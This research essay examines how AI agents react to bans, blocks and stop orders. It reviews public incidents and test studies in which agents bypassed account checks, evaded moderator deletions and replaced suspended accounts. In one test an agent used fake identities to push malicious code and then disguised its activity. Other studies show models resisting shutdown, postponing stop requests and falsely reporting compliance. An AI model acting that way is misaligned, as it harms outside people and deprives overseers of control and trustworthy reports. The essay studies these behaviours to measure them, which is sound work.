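In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh suggests that the scaffold may be responsible for much of the agent's behavior. A file called the "soul document" sets the agent's personality, and the default version tells it to "have opinions" and to "be resourceful before asking". The operator can edit the file, and so can the agent while running. Shambaugh imagines an operator adding that the agent is a "scientific coding specialist" who improves open-source code and writes about the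 experience. With those instructions in its prompt, the model might treat a rejection as an attack on its identity, and writing an indignant blog post would be consistent with the default instructions to have opinions and be resourceful.

This is a guess about one agent, but researchers could test it by giving the same model the same rejection with and without those lines in the file. If the attacks disappeared when the lines were removed, the hostility would come more from the file than from any general tendency of the model to fight rejection. Even then, it could be difficult to divide responsibility between the model and the scaffold, which includes the file, because the agent may have written some of the lines itself in an earlier session.

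The blog post would also be less surprising if the agent had been told to write about its experience, because a rejection would give it something to report. Gizmodo notes that a post titled "Today's Topic", which looks like a template, appeared on the agent's blog before the attack. That suggests a posting routine, although a person could have been filling in the template. The Wall Street Journal could not establish who had created the agent when it covered the dispute.

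### The appeal to Toot Wales

The agent that tried to join the Mastodon server Toot Wales in September 2026 was more clearly trying to regain what it had lost. On 7 September, jaz published part of its appeal and complained of "being rules-lawyered". The agent said it had done none of four things that the server's policy prohibits: mirroring content, posting hashtags automatically, cross-posting unoriginal material, and cross-posting without supervision.

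Both the appeal and the agent's email to the help line went to people who could restore the account. The appeal also addressed the policy in detail, which makes it better evidence of a goal than a generic plea would be. But a model can write such an appeal just by reading the policy and producing a suitable answer.

The email would be more informative if we knew when the agent sent it. If it wrote to the help line only after its appeal failed, that would be a route change. If it sent both messages at once, it may have been instructed to contact every address it could find. We also don't know who operated the agent. If someone told it to get an account on Toot Wales, it had a task goal, and the appeal would be an ordinary part of that task. This agent did the most of the four to recover its access, but the only public evidence is a single short post.

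### Has an agent returned under a new name by itself?

As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented public case of an agent that opened a new account after a ban without being told to. Two incidents from May to July are close enough to examine.

One took place on RubyGems, a site where programmers share packages of code for the language Ruby. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attribute it to a large group of OpenAI's internal agents working on web-lookup tasks. The agents bypassed the site's email confirmation to create many accounts, and they used uploaded packages to retrieve public information from British local government websites. The dates are suggestive:

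- On 11 and 12 May, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages.
- On 12 May, RubyGems stopped accepting new users. The next day it reported that the spam had ended, and it removed more than 500 malicious packages.
- On 16 May, it reopened registration.
- On 26 and 27 May, agents published five more packages, followed by 83 on 18 June.

As far as the evidence shows, the agents that created many accounts in early May were not replacing banned ones. There is also no sign that the agents active in June knew about the removals in May. They may have been new runs of similar tasks that arrived at the same method, rather than the same group returning after the site reopened. Ten days passed between the reopening and the next upload, which is slight evidence against the idea that agents were waiting to return. Kitts and colleagues had no access to the agents' reasoning and could not tell why they chose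 this approach.

The other incident has better evidence of agents adapting to a moderator. TechSpot reports that from 11 May to 2 July, agents made 14,666 edits under 3,103 names to DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki. They used it as a message board to share answers to their assigned tasks. *Incident 1668* in the AI Incident Database records that a moderator deleted pages and that the agents reportedly created backups to evade the deletions. OpenAI objected to descriptions of the activity as hacking.

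Making a backup is another way to return after a deletion, and it is stronger evidence of goal-directedness than reposting the deleted page. A backup has no use until somebody deletes the original, so the agents were preparing for an obstacle they had not yet met, which a ball in a bowl cannot do. It is less certain what they thought the obstacle was. Programmers make backups in case files disappear for any reason, and an agent might treat a moderator's deletion as a technical fault.

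The names aren't evidence of ban evasion either. They average fewer than five edits each, which would fit separate runs signing their messages better than a few agents replacing banned accounts. There may not have been any single agent that persisted. The pages worked as a shared memory, so a new agent could continue an earlier one's work even if the earlier one had stopped for good. OpenAI's task system kept supplying the agents, though that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI told them to use the wiki.

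After researchers found activity on more sites, Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had been "even more persistent and clever" than originally known, since they had tried many venues and approaches. This is persistence in the everyday sense, but moving between sites is a response to enforcement only if one site blocked a route before the agent tried the next. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed that OpenAI agents had made unapproved edits. Those edits would also be a response to enforcement only if they followed a block, and Greig's report does not describe one.

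Agents can create extra accounts when those are useful. According to Willison's *348 posts tagged “ai-ethics”* (2026), an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test opened a second account to vouch for its own malicious code, but the agent was not returning after a ban.

### The aggrieved user as a script

A model may also protest because protest usually follows a block in the text it was trained on. Many posts about unfair moderators follow the same pattern: the author admits a small fault, insists that the work was good, and then complains about the moderators' behaviour. TomWikiAssist's blog post follows this pattern, and the agent's talk page complaint cited Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks, as an angry human editor might.

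The people and agents around a model can encourage it to play a part. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, the programmer Simon Willison describes bots on Moltbook coaxing one another into talking like machines in a classic science fiction novel, while some observers took the chatter at face value. On Wikipedia, an editor asked TomWikiAssist whom "I" referred to, and the question may have prompted the reflections the agent later published on being neither quite a bot nor quite a person.

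Imitation explains some of the cases better than others. Posting on Moltbook was very unlikely to get anyone's Wikipedia account back, but it is what an aggrieved user would do. MJ Rathbun's change from attack to apology also fits, because human contributors are known to lose their temper and then apologize. Imitation explains the Toot Wales appeal less well, since the appeal was addressed to people who could grant it and its arguments concerned the relevant rules. But people write appeals to win them, so a model that copies good appeals will write sensible ones whether or not it is pursuing a goal.

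The text of a complaint therefore can't show whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following a script. It would help to see what the agent does after it gets what it asked for. If the editors had apologised to TomWikiAssist and stopped asking about its operator, an agent pursuing better treatment should have dropped the complaint, while one following a script might have kept going for as long as the conversation resembled a quarrel.

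An agent that is only imitating people could still do harm. Some banned people open new accounts, and a model that reproduces their complaints could do the same. Even if the agent has no lasting aim of its own, a moderator might predict its next move reasonably well by asking what an angry person would do.

A person might also have written the complaint. Fortune (2026) reported in February that there was no way to verify whether a Moltbook post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. A researcher at the security firm Wiz had obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site. Some Wikipedia editors suspected that TomWikiAssist was a hoax. One replied that the answer made no difference to how they should proceed, which is sensible for protecting an encyclopedia, but the answer matters a great deal to anyone using the case as evidence about AI agents.

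### The agents that make no news

Many outlets published articles about TomWikiAssist, while HermeneuticMind got a few lines in one of those articles. Journalists have almost nothing to write about when an agent stops after a block, so protesting agents are greatly overrepresented in the published cases.

Suppose websites block 1,000 agents, of which 990 stop and 10 complain publicly. If journalists cover half of the agents that complain and one in 500 of those that stop, readers will hear about five that complained and about two that stopped. About 70% of the published cases would then involve a complaint, although only 1% of the blocked agents complained.

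Agents that return undetected are also missing from the record. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*, Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who blocked TomWikiAssist, said Wikipedia was lucky that the agent operated in the open. If an agent opened a second account, edited at a human pace and never disclosed what it was, editors might never connect the two accounts. Outside researchers didn't notice the OpenAI agents on DSEWiki until late August, well after the activity had ended, even though the agents had made thousands of public edits. The lack of a documented case of unprompted ban evasion is therefore only weak evidence that it has never happened.

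## What do agents do in tests when they are refused or told to stop?

Researchers who run a test know what the agent's instructions were and whether it saw that it was blocked, which outsiders rarely know about public incidents. They can also repeat the test with one detail changed. The most informative case so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, AISI found that some of the agents it was testing had targeted real people on the internet.

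### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a "capture the flag" exercise, in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag. The runs used seven models and two networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
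|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One agent running on Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions in a single long effort, so the number of runs is a better measure of how common the behaviour was.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub that had no connection to the exercise. It submitted the code as a proposed change and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. After someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity to continue.

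Only the steps after the challenge are clearly persistence after enforcement. AISI describes the invented identities before the challenge, so the pressure may have begun before anyone had refused anything. The agent also used those identities as sockpuppets rather than to get around a ban. Its editing of its earlier activity is stronger evidence of goal-directedness, because that did nothing to retrieve the flag and could help only by making a later step easier. The agent only considered taking a new identity, which would have let it return under another name.

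However, the same agent had already replaced suspended accounts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study, includes the agent's notes, which show that GitHub instantly suspended two accounts it had opened. The agent noted a likely reason, registered a third account differently, and got it to work. This fits the definition of ban evasion, and it is a route change rather than a retry loop because the agent responded to the reason for the failure. No example from ordinary use is yet as well documented. The instant suspensions probably came from an automatic filter, though, and the agent may have treated them as a technical fault rather than a decision to keep it out.

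It is also hard to separate one agent's persistence from another's. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. The work could continue after the agent that started it had stopped, as on the programming wiki DSEWiki.

### Why the agent kept going

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task. It kept looking for a way to do so, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people, although nobody had told it to. In October 2026, OpenAI similarly described some conduct by its own agents as possible over-persistence.

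The conditions of the test made this more likely. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with safety training did not need that instruction. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended scope.

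AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. That would fit the high rates of blind goal-directedness that Shayegani and colleagues found on contradictory and impossible requests. But task difficulty doesn't fully explain the incident, since in some runs agents broke rules even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

The agent's standing instructions, which Järviniemi and colleagues published, included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" and advice to try different methods. This is sensible advice for a puzzle, but it means that some of the agent's persistence came from the operator. The instructions are unlikely to explain the agent's choice of target, because the great majority of runs went as intended.

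The agent's behaviour might be excused if it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. It called the people it was targeting "personas", and AISI could not at first be certain when it understood that its actions were real. The follow-up study was designed to test this.

### Replaying the attack

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the record with a summary for the model to work from. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from when the agent was about to submit its malicious code. They then gave it back to the model and let it continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so that nothing it did could affect anyone. If the agent had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

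The researchers first replaced misleading words, for example changing "personas" to "people". They then made as many as 16 further edits, most of them indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. They ran 25 replays for each of nine versions, from no edits to all 16.

With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack these people and to undo anything it had already done to them, it still continued in 3 of 25.

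Those three runs are worrying, but the drop from 25 to 3 is just as important. Facts about the target made no visible difference to whether Mythos 5 attacked, but a direct prohibition stopped it most of the time. Given 3 attacks in 25 runs, the true rate at which it would ignore such a prohibition could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model was working from contradictory notes. An operator would more often put a rule like this in the main instructions, where the model might be more likely to follow it.

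Some of the edits should have led even an agent that cared only about the flag to look for another route. One described the maintainer as unlikely to accept any change. Another described the project's software as unused in the exercise, so the attack would not lead to the flag. Mythos 5 didn't look for another route, so its behaviour looks more like sticking to a plan than pursuing the flag.

Another possibility is that Mythos 5 did not accept the notes as true. Järviniemi and colleagues asked it about the maintainer after each turn of these replays. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned from its tools and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs,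 no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain the poor reasoning well.

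Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they had no access to the details of that training and describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, it is harder to interpret any test in which researchers change the facts and look for a change in behaviour. An agent that carries on may be following a habit without having a goal, or it may have a goal and have explained the new facts away. Researchers have to find out how the agent interpreted the new facts before they can decide between these explanations.

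### What models say and what they do

In replays with about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With more edits, it said this even more often but attacked just as often as before.

Järviniemi and colleagues asked seven models whether a real person would be harmed, and found the same kind of gap between answers and behaviour in six of them, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never continued the attack. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

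One explanation is that the question prompts a model to consider real-world harm, while the task does not. Among the replays in which a model attacked, the share containing any explicit reasoning about real-world harm ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. In many of the others, the model may have been able to give the right answer if asked, but never considered the harm while working. This would fit Shayegani and colleagues' finding that telling agents to pause and reflect often reduced unwanted actions. The researchers themselves suggest, but did not test, that safety training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

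Whichever explanation is right, an agent's statement that it understands why it was blocked is weak evidence that it will respect the block. Stopping can also be incomplete, because the models that gave up the attack typically did not undo what the agent had already done to the maintainer.

### Eight models in 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each exercise had an assigned target and opened with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

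| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
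| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but probably different dispositions. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so it might behave differently if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of the task. An observer who saw only that both had stopped could not tell them apart.

The score for Opus 4.8 may be too low. The model reasoned at such length that it ran out of room for text in 153 of 200 runs. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs but tried to deliver the code in only 8%.

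These rates show that the behaviour was not limited to one agent or one company. They can't tell us how often agents attack strangers in ordinary work, because the scenarios recreated the conditions of the incident and every model ran without its cyber filters.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

An order to shut down closes every route to an outcome, not just one as a block does. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested how models respond to such an order (summarised in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

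Three of the most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the cause might be conflicting instructions. The user had told the model both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they varied the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setup and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

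| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with shutdown | 84% |
| Clear priority for shutdown over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which did not resist in any of 500 runs. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication using o4-mini and Palisade's code. Under the original prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. Under the clearer prompt, it resisted in none of 100 runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

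All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after the task (last row of the table). This is the best evidence on why they resisted in other cases, and it suggests they probably wanted to finish the maths problems rather than stay active for its own sake. The researchers concede that the models could still have a mild preference for survival, since this setup is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

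The interpretation of the results with clearer instructions is more disputed. One commenter on the post argued that the model infers that avoiding shutdown would help with its task and complies only because it gives an explicit instruction more weight, so ambiguity is the wrong explanation. One of the researchers replied that the model's reasoning about its immediate task is enough to explain the results, without a general drive to preserve itself.

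Both agree that the model resisted in order to finish its work, but they differ over what to expect when nobody has written a rule. If the commenter is right, fixing one prompt does little to prevent persistence elsewhere, and it should reappear in any situation the instructions don't cover. The AISI incident fits that prediction fairly well, since its agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. But most agents in that test did leave outsiders alone, so a missing instruction doesn't always lead to this behavior.

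Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about the shutdown results. Palisade's study used a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained after models were told to comply. Later work has covered a much wider range of tasks.

### Stop requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of agents doing programming work and observed what each model did next. It used 50 tasks from each of three sources: the standard benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and real developers' sessions with coding agents. Testing seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each task gave 63,000 trials.

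An agent told to stop can't always know who sent the message, a problem that earlier tests had mostly ignored. Attackers plant false instructions in files and web pages, and a well-designed agent should ignore those. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave each model a way to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. They also ran one version without the check and another with unauthorised stop requests planted in the data the agent was reading. Authentication affected the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

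| Model | Did not comply, check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

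With the check, Fable 5 complied every time, and it almost never stopped for a planted request. It was therefore probably being cautious about who was giving the order when it appeared to be one of the more defiant models without the check. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of the planted requests, so its apparent obedience in the first two columns may reflect a readiness to stop for anyone more than respect for the operator.

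It is also hard to tell why an agent ignores a notice on a website. Editors tried to halt TomWikiAssist by posting a text string, which was an unsigned command on a page that anyone could edit. An agent that ignored such a string might be determined to continue or might be following good security practice.

Doubt about authority doesn't explain every refusal. In the real developers' sessions, 1.4% of responses failed to comply, and 60.8% of those came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one benchmark run, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In 18.5% of the failures in real sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for delaying shutdown, possibly by mistake.

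Compliance also depended on the kind of request. With the signature check available, agents were most likely to comply when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. In the real sessions, 0.3% carried on after that message, compared with 2.7% after a plain order to stop. This resembles outcome devaluation, because the cancelled task was no longer worth finishing. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the six messages differed in several other ways, and without the signature check agents were most likely to comply with an emergency halt from a human overseer.

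A warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget sometimes made it hurry. Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", even though the warning had also ordered it to stop at once. An agent that hurries as its budget runs out is behaving as if the outcome matters, but Kimi K3 had also misread the order.

How close an agent is to finishing does not reliably predict whether it will stop when told to. On SWE-bench, the rate of non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests at the start of the record to 1.2% for those at the end, and statements by models that the work was almost complete became more common. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked near the middle and then fell.

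In 77% of the cases of non-compliance without a signature check, the model went on with its work without refusing or asking for a delay. Some of these models may have considered the request and rejected it, while others may have given it no weight. Biyani and colleagues recorded only the immediate response and did not carry out any commands, so their results cannot show whether an agent that ignored one request would have continued after a second.

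### Did the models think it was real?

A model that suspects it is in a test may break rules it would normally follow if it thinks the people and systems around it are simulated, because then nobody can get hurt. It may instead follow rules more closely than usual if it thinks someone is checking its conduct. Researchers usually mean this second case when they refer to *evaluation awareness*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according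 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Mythos 5 said in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, although it correctly identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues think their data can't settle whether better training produced both changes or the suspicion itself held the models back. Until someone finds a test that the newer models don't recognise, their low attack rates are only weak evidence that they would leave a stranger alone.

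GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its tool calls were fabricated. Its 32% rate of attempted attacks might therefore be lower on the real internet, although the attacks broke the limits of the task even in a simulation. Similarly, Google DeepMind found that in a third of the shutdown runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply at once, the model expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge.

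A model's belief that it is in a simulation is not enough reason to dismiss its bad behaviour, because models sometimes believe this when it is false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. Those models had more reason to believe they were in a simulation than Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, since their instructions said they were in one without internet access, which a configuration error had made untrue. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found models expressing awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

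Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other case as serious as those four. This suggests that such incidents are rare even in tests, but a search like this can miss cases in which the model's reasoning makes an attack sound legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have failed to flag Mythos 5 in one of the four cases for that reason.

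More realistic tests would help. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged about 0.95 or higher for the benchmark tasks with a stop request and 0.79 for the real developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from genuine use. Non-compliance in the developers' sessions fell between the rates for the two benchmarks, so realism alone didn't clearly raise or lower compliance. However, the judges were not the models under test, so the agents may have detected signs of a test that the judges missed.

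An agent that is blocked while editing an encyclopedia has much less reason to suspect a test than one in a cybersecurity exercise, so models that did not suspect a test are a better guide to how it will behave. Of the eight models in AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked most often, and it rarely said it suspected a test.

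## How could an agent's response to a block be measured?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a validated measure of how AI agents respond to a block. Validating one would mean showing that an agent's score predicts what it does after blocks on other sites and in other tasks. The Falling Tower task measures something close to a response to a block, but its interruption is an accident rather than a decision. Everitt and colleagues think it would take hundreds of tasks across many fields to establish goal-directedness as a robust concept. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose tasks conflicted with a rule, but gave them nobody to appeal to. The design below therefore combines existing methods, and nobody has yet run it as a whole.

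### A simulated website

Researchers would build a copy of a site such as Wikipedia, with articles, talk pages, an appeal form and simulated moderators, and cut it off from the internet. They would give the agent an account and a task, such as publishing an article on a forecasting method. After a few edits, a moderator blocks the account and gives a reason, for example that automated accounts need approval. The agent can then stop, appeal, repeat the edit, complain on another simulated site or open a second account. All of these options have to work in the simulation, or researchers can learn little from the agent's choice.

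Lee and colleagues have already built much of what this measurement needs. Their 97 scenarios take place in seven fictional organisations, and the agent can finish each task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacks a second signature. Code checks the tool logs and the final state of the server to determine whether the agent broke the rule. The simulation runs on its own clock, so an agent can wait for hours of simulated time without delaying the experiment.

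Timing matters for appeals because an agent that has appealed may reasonably wait three days for an answer. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the people who could approve an exception were unavailable until the task ended. When the researchers wanted the agent to keep working, the software treated waiting as stopping. A test of how agents respond to blocks should count waiting for a decision as a separate response.

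The researchers would record which of these responses the agent gave, how many distinct routes it tried, how much effort they took and when it stopped. The number of routes, like the loop rate, depends on what counts as a different attempt. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) distinguishes a "mechanical loop", in which an agent repeats the same command, from a "rigid strategy", in which it changes details but keeps the failing approach, and a "strategic pivot" to a different tool or path. Only a pivot should count as a new route. When researchers in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) prevented a model from repeating a failed call word for word, it made the same call with pieces of the error message attached, which would not count as a new route.

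Cost can reveal a change of route that a count would miss. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents with and without enforced security limits. On two tasks that they ran many times with one agent, the median cost per run roughly tripled under the limits, almost always because the agent gave up the blocked route and built a substitute. But retries also cost money, and runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused requests. Researchers should therefore record the cost of each route separately.

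An agent can count as having stopped even if it keeps working. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts an agent as holding back if it does the safe parts of a task and refuses or flags the rest. By the same logic, an agent that leaves the blocked article alone and works on something it may still edit has stopped pursuing the blocked goal.

An agent's statements about stopping are a poor measure of whether it stops. *SurvAIval* (2026), a test of self-preservation, found that agents usually agreed to an unwelcome step and then put it off, returned to other work or let the episode end, rather than refusing outright. In a sample of 20 runs in which Gemma 4 26B had broken a rule, Lee and colleagues found that the model falsely claimed compliance in its final report in 12.

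### How long until the agent stops?

Survival analysis can measure how long agents stay active after a block, even if some are still active when the test ends. Medical researchers use it to describe how long patients live after a treatment when some are still alive at the end of the study. A survival curve starts at 100% at the moment of the block and shows the share of agents still active after each step. If the curve drops at once and then stays flat, most agents either stop immediately or continue for the rest of the test. A steady decline means that agents stop a few at a time.

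Suppose moderators block ten agents. Four stop at the first step, which leaves 60%. Two of the other six stop at step 5, which leaves 60% × 4/6, or 40%. At step 8, a server fault ends two runs. Nobody knows when those agents would have stopped, so they drop out of the calculation without lowering the curve. At step 12, one of the last two agents stops, and the curve falls to 40% × 1/2, or 20%. If the researchers had counted the interrupted agents as giving up, they would have got 10%. The general formula is

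S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of agents that stop at step i, nᵢ is the number still going just before that step, and the product covers every step up to t.

Statisticians call the interrupted runs *censored*. The method assumes that those agents would otherwise have lasted about as long as the rest. A spending limit can break this assumption, because an agent that tries expensive new routes runs out of money sooner than one that retries cheaply. Using the same step limit for every run is safer.

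Limits on time or steps can end a large share of runs. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get research software working, separates these runs from those the agent ended itself. GPT-5.4-Mini ended 45 of its 51 runs itself, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended only 25 of 51. A simple average of stopping times would therefore understate DeepSeek's persistence much more than GPT's.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) used survival curves to analyze 84,540 runs of a marshmallow test for language models. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and end the run or keep waiting for a larger one. The agent waited to the end in about five of every six runs. The researchers also estimated how each condition changed the *hazard*, the probability that an agent gives in at a given step if it hasn't already. In a block test,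 the hazard would show whether an open appeal channel makes agents stop sooner, and at what point.

Bogdanov and colleagues also classified the reasons agents gave for taking the small reward. Among agents told to play a child, 53.8% cited impulse or craving, compared with 18.7% of those told to play an older person. About a fifth of the agents that gave in late cited fatigue or boredom, although software does not get tired. An agent's stated reason for stopping may therefore reflect the role it is playing more than what made it stop.

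Agents also stop when nobody has blocked them. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that on one set of long tasks, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of its budget. A curve for blocked agents is therefore informative only when compared with a curve for the same agents without a block. The paper also found that agents were especially likely to stop just after submitting work, so an agent that stops after an appeal may be treating the appeal as finished work rather than accepting the block.

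### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Several explanations can predict the same response, so the researchers would change one condition at a time and see how the agent responds. In the table, the task goal is to get the article published, and the standing goal is to get the agent's own work accepted. The last column describes an agent that returns only because its operator told it to.

| Comparison | Retry loop | Task goal | Standing goal | Operator's instruction |
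|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical error instead of a refusal | Repeats the action after either | Tries another route after an error; more likely to appeal or stop after a refusal | Defends its work after a refusal, but has nothing to defend after an error | Returns after either |
| Task withdrawn, or completed by someone else | Continues | Stops | Keeps promoting its own version | Continues until the operator cancels the instruction |
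| Clear rule instead of a vague one | No change | Drops forbidden routes but keeps permitted ones | Does the same, but may dispute the rule | No change if told to return regardless |
| Memory erased instead of kept | Continues if the scaffold does the retrying | Starts the task again, unaware of the block | Drops this dispute but acts the same way in the next one | Returns if the instruction is still in the prompt |
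| Automatic retries off instead of on | Stops if the retries came from the scaffold | Repeats less but still tries new routes | Repeats less but still defends its work | Still returns |
| Operator urges it on instead of staying silent | No change | Continues either way, perhaps longer when urged | Continues either way | Returns only when urged |
| No appeal channel instead of an open one | No change | Tries another permitted route or stops | Complains elsewhere | Does whatever the operator specified |

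These predictions are for pure cases, and a real agent may combine several. An agent with a task goal should also commit fewer forbidden acts if it gives weight to rules.

Comparing how an agent responds to an error and to a refusal tests whether it distinguishes a broken tool from somebody's decision. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that without a hint about what to try next, all nine models they tested switched to another tool less often after a denial than after a technical fault. Davidovich and colleagues' agents met the security limits only as ordinary error messages. They rarely gave up early on solvable tasks (2.7% of runs with the limits, 2.4% without), but they ran out of time more often with the limits. Researchers should therefore expect agents to persist often after errors, and measure how much less they persist after refusals.

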